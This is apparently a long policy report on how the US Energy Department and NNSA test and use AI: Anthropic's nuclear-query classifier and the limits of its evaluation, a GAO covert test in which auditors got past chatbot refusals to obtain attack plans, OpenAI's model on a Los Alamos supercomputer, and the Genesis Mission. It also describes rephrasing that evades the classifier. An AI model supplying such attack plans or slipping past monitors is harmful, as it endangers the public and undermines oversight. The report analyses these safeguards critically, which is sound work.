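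The synthetic prompts were a sensible solution because they let NNSA check the classifier's work without reading anyone's conversations, but they also limit what the test can show. Anthropic made them from NNSA's examples, and NNSA had written the list behind the classifier, so the test measured how well the classifier recognised what its makers already had in mind. A developer who adjusts a program after each round of testing will also tend to improve its score on that particular test. Anthropic does not say whether its final figures came from fresh prompts.

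In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

Anthropic did not state what share of the test prompts were concerning, but it can be calculated from the three numbers. There were no false alarms, so every mistake was a missed weapons query. The classifier missed 5.2 percent of those queries, and these misses made up 3.8 percent of all the prompts. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 shows that about 73 percent of the prompts were concerning and 27 percent were harmless. An Anthropic spokesperson put the total at more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. With exactly 300 prompts, about 220 would have been concerning and about 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed 11 or 12.

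About 73 percent of the prompts in Anthropic's test set should have been flagged, so a program that flagged every prompt would have scored 73 percent. In real traffic, hardly anyone who talks to Claude is trying to build a bomb, and a program that flagged nothing would score nearly 100 percent. The overall accuracy figure is therefore close to meaningless outside the test. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are the useful measures, but the false-alarm rate is based on about 80 prompts.

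### What zero false alarms can show

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *p* of harmless conversations. If each test prompt is an independent draw from such conversations, the chance of no false alarms in *N* harmless prompts is (1 − *p*)^*N*. This chance is tiny when *p* is large, so a test with no false alarms rules out large values of *p*. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of *p* that would produce such a result only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

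With 80 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as 3/80, or 3.75 percent. The table shows the same calculation for larger tests that also produced no false alarms.

| Harmless prompts in the test | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | False alarms per million harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.75% | up to 37,500 |
| 300 | 1% | up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 1,000 |
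| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 100 |

If ten people with bad intentions were among a million harmless users, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them at the detection rate Anthropic measured. At the highest false-positive rate in the table, reviewers would have to look through about 4,000 flagged conversations for each real case. At the lowest, they would have to look through about 12, a workload a small team could finish in a morning.

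These figures are ceilings, not estimates. The true rate may be far below 3.75 percent, but 80 prompts are too few to show whether it is. The calculation also assumes that the prompts resembled real harmless conversations. If they were all about nuclear subjects, the ceiling applies to a million nuclear conversations, and the rate for conversations about recipes is surely lower. If they were tidier than real conversations, the true rate could be above the ceiling. Anthropic wrote that its results suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning," but 80 prompts cannot support a claim that broad.

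### The classifier on real conversations

Anthropic had already turned the classifier on for a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The classifier raised some false alarms when nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, flagging conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second tool, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews a group of flagged conversations together. The extra context made it clear that people were discussing the news.

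The second stage makes false alarms much less of a worry, because a flag leads to another automated review instead of cutting off, for example, a nuclear engineering student doing her homework. It doesn't help with conversations that the classifier misses, since only flagged conversations get the closer look.

For the same reason, Anthropic can't measure the detection rate by watching real traffic. It would have to plant concerning conversations and count how many the classifier caught. Something similar happened by accident when some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know the classifier was running, tested Claude with deliberately concerning prompts and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one way, since the testers weren't writing for the classifier. But Anthropic does not say how many prompts they used or whether the classifier missed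 any. It reports no rates for real traffic and describes no other successful catch.

A classifier that misses one concerning conversation in 19 could still be quite effective as a monitor. Someone seriously working on a weapon would probably need many conversations, and Anthropic would have to catch only one to start looking at the account. If misses were independent, the chance of missing three conversations in a row would be about one in 7,000. But they probably aren't independent, because a phrasing that gets past the classifier once is likely to do so again, and a careful person would keep using it.

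Quiet monitoring has another advantage over blocking. If Claude stopped answering whenever a conversation touched on one of NNSA's indicators, a patient user could work out which topics NNSA considers sensitive.

### When the evaluator helps design the safeguard

NNSA chose the classifier's indicators, supplied the examples and confirmed the labels. If it later assesses whether Claude is safe enough against nuclear misuse, it will be judging a safeguard it helped build. Accountants call this a self-review threat, and because of it auditors are not supposed to keep their clients' books.

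Some of the danger comes from the motives of both sides. An NNSA official who found that the classifier was failing would be reporting a weakness in the agency's own list, and would embarrass a project that both sides had held up as a model for others. Anthropic also has reasons to stay on good terms with the department. It lists the classifier and the introduction of Claude at Livermore among its past projects with the department, and says that it hopes to expand the relationship. Still, this conflict looks mild compared with the old Atomic Energy Commission's, because NNSA does not sell the classifier and the terrorism experts who test AI models have good reason to want it to work.

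Shared blind spots worry me less as a matter of bad faith than they should as a matter of engineering.

If NNSA's red teamers overlooked a route to a weapon, the list would omit it, the classifier would not be designed to detect it, and prompts made from NNSA's examples would not reveal the gap. The list presumably also leaves out the most closely held details on purpose, because uncleared staff are allowed to read it, so the classifier may be weakest on the subjects that matter most.

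If NNSA had stayed out of the design to protect its independence, Anthropic would have had to guess at the warning signs, and the safeguard would probably have been worse. It would be better to have one group help with the design and another try to defeat it. Los Alamos and Livermore would suit these roles well because they are rivals. Scientists at one laboratory could write the indicators, and scientists at the other could run a copy of the classifier on a classified computer and attack it with questions that contain real secrets. This would not put any user's privacy at risk, and no secrets would leave the building. NNSA could then publish the result as a single percentage. Anthropic does not mention a test of this kind in its account.

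### Whether knowledge is the main obstacle

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could set up similar safeguards with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily do this. The Forum's research suggests that the classifier may address the less serious danger.

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum and VCDNP, the Vienna disarmament centre, held workshops for AI and nuclear security experts. The workshops concentrated on the security of civilian nuclear sites and avoided weapons design. According to the Forum's *Research Update* (2026), the nuclear experts were most concerned about theft of material that could go into a bomb and sabotage that releases a lot of radiation. The Forum concluded that the main obstacle for a would-be bomb-maker is getting high-quality nuclear material rather than learning what to do with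 it. It suggested that testing and strengthening the defences of nuclear sites might be more useful than concentrating on AI models.

That conclusion is convenient for the Forum's members, which are AI companies, because it leaves most of the work to others. It is hard to dispute for a terrorist group, since a chatbot cannot supply plutonium. It is less convincing for a government that already has reactors or enrichment plants but lacks experienced designers. It is also weaker for dirty bombs, which can use radioactive sources found in hospitals and industry. A classifier costs little compared with guarding a nuclear site, so there is little reason to choose between them.

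The Forum's experts thought AI could help someone get past the guards by piecing together a site's weak points from scattered public information, refining a plan of attack, or writing convincing messages to deceive the staff. These abilities would be just as useful against a dam or a power station. NNSA's indicators concern weapons development, so it is unclear whether the classifier would flag a conversation about breaking into a storage site.

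The Frontier Model Forum now has a standing programme on the subject. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page says that the Forum wants to develop shared descriptions of the threats, along with evaluations and safeguards, and that it will publish material only after experts have reviewed it, in case it is dangerous. One of the Forum's aims, according to the *Research Update*, is to design nuclear security evaluations that need no classified information. Outsiders could check those evaluations, unlike NNSA's.

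### Congress's auditors try four chatbots

In spring 2026, staff at the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get attack plans of the sort that worried the Forum's experts. Its report *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on November 18, says that all four supplied information that could help somebody carry out an attack.

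None of the four attacks was nuclear or radiological. Two of the chatbots gave information on building and setting off a bomb in a vehicle to cause mass casualties. A third described attacking the electrical grid with drones, and the fourth described attacking it with firearms. The plans included targets, locations, timing and methods, and each took less than 12 hours to produce. The investigators used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible. They did not say which company's chatbot produced which plan.

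The chatbots refused requests or removed information, and the companies sometimes suspended accounts. The investigators got around all of these safeguards with common techniques. They acknowledged that the information was not new, but said the chatbots had compiled it in hours rather than weeks or months.

The auditors' results show why testing on synthetic prompts isn't enough. The auditors kept rewording their requests until they got an answer, as a determined attacker would, while Anthropic's published detection rate comes from prompts that were not reworded in this way. The auditors did not ask about nuclear weapons, so their results don't show that Claude's nuclear classifier would fail.

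The Government Accountability Office is also independent in ways that NNSA is not. It does not build AI for weapons work, it answers to Congress rather than to the Secretary of Energy, and it published its main findings within months. It could publish them partly because information about vehicle bombs and power lines is not automatically classified. Most of a report on nuclear weapon designs would probably have stayed classified.

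### What the companies publish now

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a long document describing the model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. Recent cards contain very little about nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, has a section of less than a page on radiological and nuclear risks, while the results of the biological tests take up about ten pages. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic measures the model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and two for risks from AI acting autonomously, but none for nuclear risks.

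*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order came between the two cards. It may be unrelated to the missing threshold, which could reflect a change in how Anthropic organises its safety policy. The model may also have been tested even though the threshold is missing.

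Similarly, the capabilities assessment in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has headings for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, but none for nuclear weapons.

Companies have a better excuse for saying little about nuclear evaluations than about biological ones, because publishing a detailed nuclear result could be a crime. But they could still state in a model's system card, without revealing anything secret, whether NNSA had tested that model, whether it did so before or after release, and whether the company changed anything as a result.

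## OpenAI's models on a nuclear weapons computer at Los Alamos

NNSA's weapons scientists use the same kind of AI models that its counterterrorism office tests. Since 2025, scientists at its three weapons laboratories have used an OpenAI model on a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. NNSA has also looked for partners to build AI on its secret data and used a commercial model to help design a test vehicle for its nuclear weapons programme.

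### How o3 reached Venado

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced its partnership with OpenAI on January 30, 2025, ten days after President Trump took office. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI presented the deal as part of an effort to work with the new administration. OpenAI would install one of its o-series models on a supercomputer called Venado, with help from Microsoft. The o-series models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

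Venado dates from 2024. It has 2,560 Nvidia chips that combine an ordinary processor with the graphics processor used for AI, and 920 chips with only ordinary processors. It was the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer in August 2025.

OpenAI's representatives brought the model to Los Alamos that May, accompanied by armed guards, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. They carried the weights of o3, then one of the company's newest models, in locked metal briefcases. (Vox's parent company has a partnership with OpenAI, which the article disclosed.)

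Los Alamos has its own copy of OpenAI's model weights, which most OpenAI customers never receive, on computers with no internet connection. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory said in its announcements whether the laboratory may retrain its copy or must delete it if the partnership ends.

NNSA (2025) confirmed on August 28 that the model was running on Venado and that the machine had moved to a classified network earlier in the year, though Vox dates the move to August. Laboratory officials had always planned the move, but it cut off some unclassified research projects.

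### What the weapons scientists do with it

Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. NNSA's examples of work for Venado included studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats." Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

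Mike Lang, who heads the laboratory's National Security AI Office, hopes AI will improve the weapons as well as help maintain them. His examples were an explosive that would not go off if dropped, and parts that would be cheaper and safer to make. The laboratory has plenty of data because the United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992.

That goes further than the work OpenAI described when it signed the agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes the laboratories' nuclear work as reducing the risk of war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. It has not said publicly whether those researchers reviewed any work on weapons design, or whether they could refuse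 to support it.

Before Los Alamos installed o3, it had tested the reasoning of the model's predecessor, o1, and had worked with OpenAI on whether advanced models could help somebody create a biological weapon. OpenAI expected the new partnership to lead to joint safety work on nuclear and radiological risks too. But when they announced the deployment, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) and NNSA did not say whether anyone had tested o3 for nuclear risk.

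OpenAI has released much stronger models since then. Its *Advancing the next era of national science* (July 2026) referred to "advanced reasoning models" on Venado without naming any, so o3 remains the only model the laboratory has publicly identified there.

NNSA has been more open about the computers. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, run with Amazon Web Services, that can handle Restricted Data classified as Secret. It will connect the laboratories and weapons factories and host NNSA's first work under the Genesis Mission. Amazon had also helped prepare Claude for NNSA's tests.

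Two weeks later, NNSA (2026) announced two more supercomputers for Los Alamos, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia's newest chips. Mission is for weapons research, and Vision is for less secret science, partly to make up for the loss of Venado.

### NNSA asks for help building its own models

On December 1, 2025, a week after Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, NNSA (2025) published a request for information called "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security." Agencies use such requests to learn what companies and universities could offer before deciding whether to buy anything. NNSA asked AI developers, cloud companies, think tanks and universities to respond by January 23. The agency's stated aims were to speed up nuclear weapons development and improve its work against proliferation.

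In *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (2025), NNSA asked how to train and fine-tune models on classified computers, how to run AI agents there, and how to combine general-purpose AI with specialised models that use its own data. A general model trained on warhead data would probably contain Restricted Data, so the company that supplied the original could not freely take back the improved version. NNSA also asked how to structure partnerships and govern shared data, which suggests that it had not settled these questions.

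NNSA said it wanted partners to develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering." The phrase did not originate with NNSA, and the department's science side used it in a parallel request, *Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025). *DOE releases request for information on transformational AI models*, an article in the University of Wisconsin newsletter eCALS, traces the department's plan to a section of the 2025 tax and spending law.

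NNSA's announcement did not define "self-improving." The term could describe a model that engineers retrain after each new experiment, which would be fairly ordinary. It could also describe a model that helps design its own successor, which OpenAI treats as a danger and tests its own models for. If NNSA meant the second kind, it might also want someone to test for the ability it was requesting.

The request did not cover testing whether a model would help an outsider make a bomb. NNSA may have left this out because it already had a testing programme. Any AI company that replied was still offering its services to an agency that might later test its models.

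### Aires Tide

On June 24, 2026, NNSA announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that it described as the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis Mission platform (NNSA, 2026). A flight test vehicle carries instruments in place of a warhead and measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target. The three weapons laboratories designed Aires Tide, an 11-foot metal cone, with NNSA's Kansas City plant.

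According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, engineers used AI tools to design the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including where to put the sensors and power connections, and to help it withstand heat and stress. They then printed the body in metal as seven nested pieces, all at once, in less than six days. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* lists the lab's contributions as simulation and AI-assisted optimisation of the payload.

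NNSA said Aires Tide was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than it would have been with traditional manufacturing. Sandia repeated the cost figure but said the laboratories did in five months what normally takes about two years, which is closer to five times faster. The two may have measured different things. Neither gave a dollar cost or said how much of the saving came from AI rather than 3D printing, though Sandia attributed a significant part of it to printing the pieces together.

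The laboratories started work on Aires Tide in October 2025, the month before Trump launched the Genesis Mission, so its connection with the mission is looser than it sounds. NNSA reported two successful drops from 32,000 feet in May, but the vehicle Sandia dropped from a balloon on May 19 was half-size, and a fall from that height is much slower than a warhead's return from space. Sandia built Aires Tide as a demonstration and does not plan to put it into production.

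Weapons engineers used a commercial model to help design the Aires Tide flight test vehicle. NNSA Administrator Williams (2026) wrote in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the laboratories had designed it with "a frontier commercial AI model" under licence, but he did not name the model. It may well have been OpenAI's, since the laboratories used Venado and Livermore's El Capitan for the design, though Livermore has also used Claude.

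Williams added that the model's guardrails were "specially configured for national security use cases." Presumably the laboratories' version answers questions that the public version would refuse. That makes sense for cleared engineers on a closed network, but it means NNSA wants opposite things from the same product. Its designers need a model that is good at weapons engineering and willing to help, while its testers are supposed to warn if the public can get such a model.

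### No visible wall inside NNSA

The law that stops the department's science officials from giving orders to NNSA doesn't separate the weapons designers from the model testers, because both work for NNSA.

The testers in Wendin Smith's counterterrorism office report to Williams, who wrote in the same article that his "foremost responsibility is to accelerate the modernization of the nuclear stockpile." *NNSA's Brandon Williams Urges Faster AI Procurement Under Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reported in July that he wanted the agency to buy AI more quickly. The people who might find fault with a model therefore answer to an official who wants to use more models soon.

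Williams has also publicly given his opinion on the question that Smith's office tests in secret. He denied that "just anyone" could "simply command AI to design a nuclear weapon" and get something useful. As support, he described the special guardrails and closed computers, but these protect the laboratories' copy and don't show what a stranger could learn from the public version or from stolen weights. Williams may have seen test results that support his view, but a tester who reached the opposite conclusion would now have to contradict their boss's published article.

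Brandon M. Williams told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that people too often present NNSA's work against proliferation as competing with deterrence (*Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, 2026). The two support each other in many ways. For example, the $910 million he requested for simulation and computing comes from the weapons budget, but he said it also supports the nonproliferation and counterterrorism missions. If the model testers use computers funded by that money, they depend on the weapons programme for part of their equipment.

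A smaller project combines building and testing more directly. *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28.4 million investment in NNSA's systems by the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computing. Part of the money is for infrastructure to "rapidly build, deploy, and rigorously test AI models for nuclear security." NNSA had told the fund that its limited facilities for developing AI were slowing its evaluations. Sharing computers is a sensible way to save money, and some of the testing may be of NNSA's own software. But if the same team runs the equipment for both jobs, an urgent building project could delay an evaluation.

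The overlap in staff is harder to measure. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* request for 2027 includes money to develop and keep nuclear experts who can evaluate frontier models. The department does not say how many of these experts also use AI in weapons work, or whether anyone records that number.

There is no public evidence of a barrier between the two groups. NNSA has separate offices and budget accounts for weapons and counterterrorism, and classified work normally limits who can see what. But it does not appear to have published any rule that would stop a Los Alamos physicist from both designing parts with OpenAI's model and grading its answers for nuclear risk. NNSA said its new Amazon cloud maintains "boundaries", but it was referring to the agencies that design and produce weapons. An internal rule may exist, and NNSA could probably publish it without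 revealing weapons secrets.

Venado also makes the laboratories less useful as a check on each other. Livermore can still catch a physics mistake by Los Alamos, but both laboratories use OpenAI's model on the same machine, and they built Aires Tide together. If dependence on OpenAI made Los Alamos reluctant to report a problem, Livermore might be reluctant for the same reason.

This dependence should matter only up to a point. If the testers found that OpenAI's public chatbot gave away too much about weapons, NNSA could tell OpenAI to fix it, and the weapons designers could keep using the copy on Venado, because only cleared people can see that copy's answers. But the finding might harm the designers' relationship with OpenAI, whose cooperation they need every time they want a newer model.

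### Whether using a model makes someone better at testing it

The best argument for the overlap is that people who use a model every day learn what it can do. A physicist who tries o3 for an afternoon may get a few poor answers and conclude that it is harmless, while a colleague who has used it for six months knows how to break a problem into pieces, which mistakes to expect, and when to ask again. A patient attacker would learn the same skills, so a test by beginners would underestimate the danger.

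The laboratories can also use a powerful model with loosened guardrails on a computer where they can discuss real weapons secrets, which few outside testers can do. This lets them see how much the model speeds up design work. If the Aires Tide engineers recorded which steps the AI shortened and which it got wrong, those records would be better evidence than exam questions.

Los Alamos and OpenAI have already used this kind of experience in biology to develop evaluations of how scientists could safely use AI in realistic laboratory conditions. That would have been hard without people who work in laboratories. The Department of Energy (2025) similarly uses its weapons expertise to assess foreign weapons programmes and possible terrorist devices.

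Experts can also misjudge how much a model would help a beginner. A weapons designer may overestimate the help because she can spot and discard a wrong answer that a terrorist group might spend months following. She could also underestimate it by dismissing as trivial an explanation of something she learned 20 years ago. The Aires Tide records would show how much AI helps a team of experts with a supercomputer, which resembles a foreign weapons programme more than a terrorist group.

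The argument from experience is a good reason to give the testers time on Venado, but a much weaker one for letting people responsible for delivering weapons with the model's help also judge its risks. A tester can spend months learning how o3 behaves without having a deadline that depends on the model. NNSA could assign some of its nuclear experts to testing for a few years at a time, give them full access to the model, and keep them off projects like Aires Tide until they finish. Because so few people are qualified, this would slow some weapons work, and Williams would have to decide whether to accept the delay.

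## The Genesis Mission and the AI systems the department is building

Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science and director of the Genesis Mission, oversees most of the department's civilian AI work. He cannot give orders to NNSA's staff, including those who test commercial models, so he cannot dictate their findings. His laboratories also build their own models, a few of which could be dangerous if misused, and it is much less clear who tests these.

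### What Trump ordered

President Trump launched the mission on November 24, 2025, with Executive Order 14363. In the order, published as the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright also compared it to the Apollo programme, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The think tank IFP supports the mission but noted in *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* that the Manhattan Project had one goal, while the department had given itself 26.

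Trump made the Secretary of Energy responsible for carrying out the mission within the department and let him choose a senior political appointee to run it day to day. The job went to Gil, who had spent decades leading research at IBM, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). The President's science adviser provides "general leadership" and brings in other agencies. Wright is therefore under presidential order to deliver AI systems. He is also the only official outside NNSA who can, through its Administrator, direct the agency's model testers.

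The main thing Wright has to deliver is the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to give scientists six things in one place:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing, for training AI models and running simulations
- AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to explore designs, assess experiments and automate routine work
- tools for prediction, simulation and design
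- foundation models for particular sciences, meaning large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks in a field
- secure access to datasets, including the government's own, companies' private data and synthetic data from the department's computers
- laboratory and factory equipment that AI can help to run.

Trump set a series of deadlines, counted from the day he signed the order.

| Days | Date in 2026 | What the Secretary had to do |
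|---|---|---|
| 60 | January 23 | List at least 20 science and technology challenges |
| 90 | February 22 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| 120 | March 24 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add others |
| 240 | July 22 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments and manufacturing |
| 270 | August 21 | Seek to demonstrate an early version of the platform on at least one challenge |

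For the last deadline, the Secretary only had to "seek to" demonstrate the platform, and only if Congress had provided the money. LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that an executive order cannot supply money or new legal powers. Much of the mission therefore depends on Congress and private partners. A department official promised to meet the goals "on an ongoing basis," according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*.

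The order's security clauses mostly concern access. The Secretary must run the platform under federal rules on classification, cybersecurity and the supply chain. He must hold outside partners to strict rules on access to data, models and computers, make them comply with export controls, and apply "the highest standards of vetting" to users. The order leaves the details to him. BISI's *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research* criticised the lack of public protocols for vetting suppliers and for deciding when to classify a model derived from government data. The lack of classification protocols could cause serious problems, because a model trained entirely on unclassified measurements might still produce secret information, and a university researcher could take a copy before anyone noticed.

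### From a dataset to a robot's next experiment

Suppose a chemist wants a molecule that will pull one rare-earth metal out of a solution containing several. The University of Illinois leads a Genesis project on a problem of this kind. Without the platform, the chemist might use published papers to guess at a promising molecule, simulate it for days, and spend weeks making it in the laboratory before finding that it doesn't work.

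The Department of Energy's slides, *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026), describe the layers of software that are supposed to speed this up. The bottom layer consists of the laboratories' supercomputers and rented cloud machines. Above it, data services catalogue old measurements, clean them up and move them to where a program can use them. The chemist could choose an existing model from a catalogue and fine-tune it on those measurements until it could predict from a molecule's structure how well it would work. This is the same idea as the surrogates that weapons scientists use in place of slow physics codes.

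An AI agent would do much of the remaining work. The design includes a "core agentic framework" with reasoning models, the type of model that OpenAI installed at Los Alamos. The agent could use the chemistry model to score 100,000 candidate molecules, send the best 50 to a supercomputer for careful simulation, and pass the best five to a robotic laboratory to make and measure. The measurements would go back into the dataset, including those from failed candidates, which scientists seldom publish. An engineer could retrain the model on the new data, and the agent could repeat the process the next morning.

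How well this works will depend heavily on the data. In the 1970s, Brookhaven National Laboratory started a collection of protein structures that grew into the Protein Data Bank. Decades later, Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. IFP cites this as an example of what government laboratories do well. It argues that the department should concentrate on such data and be more selective about building new models, because companies already lead in model building.

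The order sets no rule on how far an agent may go before a person must approve the next step. This probably doesn't matter much when the agent is working on a rare-earth molecule, since the worst likely outcome is a wasted week of robot time, but it matters more when the agent is designing microbes.

### What exists after a year

Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that the department has unveiled its platform, but a lot of it is unfinished. Gil told her that making old datasets ready for AI would still take "a huge amount of effort". A central part of the platform, the American Science Cloud, will connect data, models and computers across the laboratories. By April the department had announced $40 million for it.

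The computers are further along. Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, came online in less than a year, and the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) describes it as the mission's first supercomputer to enter service. The department plans two more, Equinox and Solstice, at Argonne. The laboratories had also expected to deploy Equinox in 2026, but the department's anniversary fact sheet of November 24 listed only one machine as deployed, so Equinox was probably late. Gil has been vocal about the government's shortage of AI computing. "The only thing we don't have a luxury on is time," he said in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

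Officials have also changed what they call the technology. In July the department was announcing projects in "AI-driven" discovery, but by October it had adopted the term "Super Intelligence", or SI. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for an AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. The department uses its term for software that designs microchips and tunes particle accelerators, so the name doesn't indicate what the systems can do.

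So far there are more projects than finished models. In December 2025 the department awarded $320 million, mostly to its own laboratories. According to Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, this included $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, led by Argonne, which is to build the "self-improving" models that the department and NNSA have both asked industry about. (This is Clare Zhang, a science policy reporter at AIP, not the Princeton researcher who wrote about born-secret models.)

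In March 2026 the department offered another $293 million for work on 21 challenges and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. Applicants came from all 50 states, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), which announced nearly 300 winners that July. An October round brought the total to 297 projects at 369 institutions. If all 297 projects came through the March call, roughly one submission in 17 succeeded.

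Most of the October money went to 12 large "Phase II" projects, which share $159 million, or about $13 million each. Teams for these projects must include a national laboratory, a company, and a university or other nonprofit. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives an idea of the range:

- Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin, a computer model that mimics a real machine, of its experimental fusion device.
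- The University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold and use it to train models for engineering crops and microbes.
- The University of Washington will build tools to design enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things.
- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will develop software that designs particle accelerators and runs them with little human help.
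- MIT will use AI to speed up calculations in fundamental particle physics.

A team led by Brookhaven is developing GridFM 2.0, an AI model for the electricity grid. The department wants it to simulate up to a billion grid scenarios in 24 hours so that planners can see where a new power line would help. Idaho National Laboratory leads Prometheus, a group of 32 partners that will use AI to design, license, build and run nuclear plants.

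In August the department also launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative. According to *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, companies, laboratories and universities will work together on a series of open-weight foundation models for science. "Open-weight" means anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own computers.

*Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, the Department of Energy's original list of 26 challenges, also includes integrating the design and production of weapons for nuclear deterrence, safeguarding nuclear materials from proliferation, and tracing nuclear and radiological material to its source. The weapons challenge is a natural extension of NNSA's use of OpenAI's model. The tracing challenge is more surprising because it covers work that belongs to NNSA's counterterrorism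 office, which also tests commercial models. That office may therefore come to rely on Genesis software, and perhaps help build it. The department has since expanded the list to 33 challenges, with 20 federal agencies taking part.

Gil has set the mission a bigger goal than any of these, which is to double within a decade the productivity and impact of American research and development, on which the country spends about a trillion dollars a year (Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026)). There is no agreed way to measure this. IFP's complaint about the 26 challenges was partly that Congress could not tell what it would be buying, and the think tank urged Gil to choose a handful of outcomes with numerical targets. The grid and nuclear power projects come closest to that, because it would be publicly clear if a reactor project failed to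 halve operating costs as promised.

### The money, and whose money it was

Around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, described these commitments as contributions towards shared research. The total can include research that agencies were already planning, and most of the Department of Energy's own Genesis spending comes out of its regular annual budget, so the figure does not represent $5 billion of new money from Congress. The 2025 tax and spending law added $150 million for civilian AI in science and $115 million for NNSA. Companies have promised a further $2.5 billion, mainly in computing and access to their models.

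For 2027, the administration asked for $1.2 billion for the department's new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that this would pay for running Lux, Equinox and Solstice, upgrading the buildings that house them, and some work on quantum computers. The administration planned to take the money from hydrogen projects that Congress had funded under President Biden, so the request did not count towards the department's headline budget.

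Both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would cap spending on Genesis work across three of the department's offices at roughly $467.8 million. This isn't directly comparable with the $1.2 billion, which was for one office and its supercomputers, but it is clearly much less than Gil wanted. The department is running on 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11. Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of money was limiting what the mission could achieve.

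Some of the department's scientists think cuts to their research are paying for the mission. In a petition called *Support for research in nuclear physics*, nuclear physicists wrote that the department had told them to expect cuts of about a third to most of their research budgets in fiscal 2026, even though Congress had funded their field well overall. They said the department had treated an instruction from Congress to prioritize running the big facilities as a reason to cut research, even though the facilities "cannot run without us". They also blamed the cuts on Genesis having no dedicated appropriation, but said they were excited to use AI.

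The 2027 request made the worry worse. It would cut the Office of Science by 13 percent, to $7.14 billion, mostly by reducing research rather than the building or operation of equipment. The Energy Sciences Coalition puts the cut to major research programmes at $890 million, or 34 percent. Every large field except fusion would lose money. Even the division that funds mathematics and computing research, on which Genesis depends, would shrink slightly.

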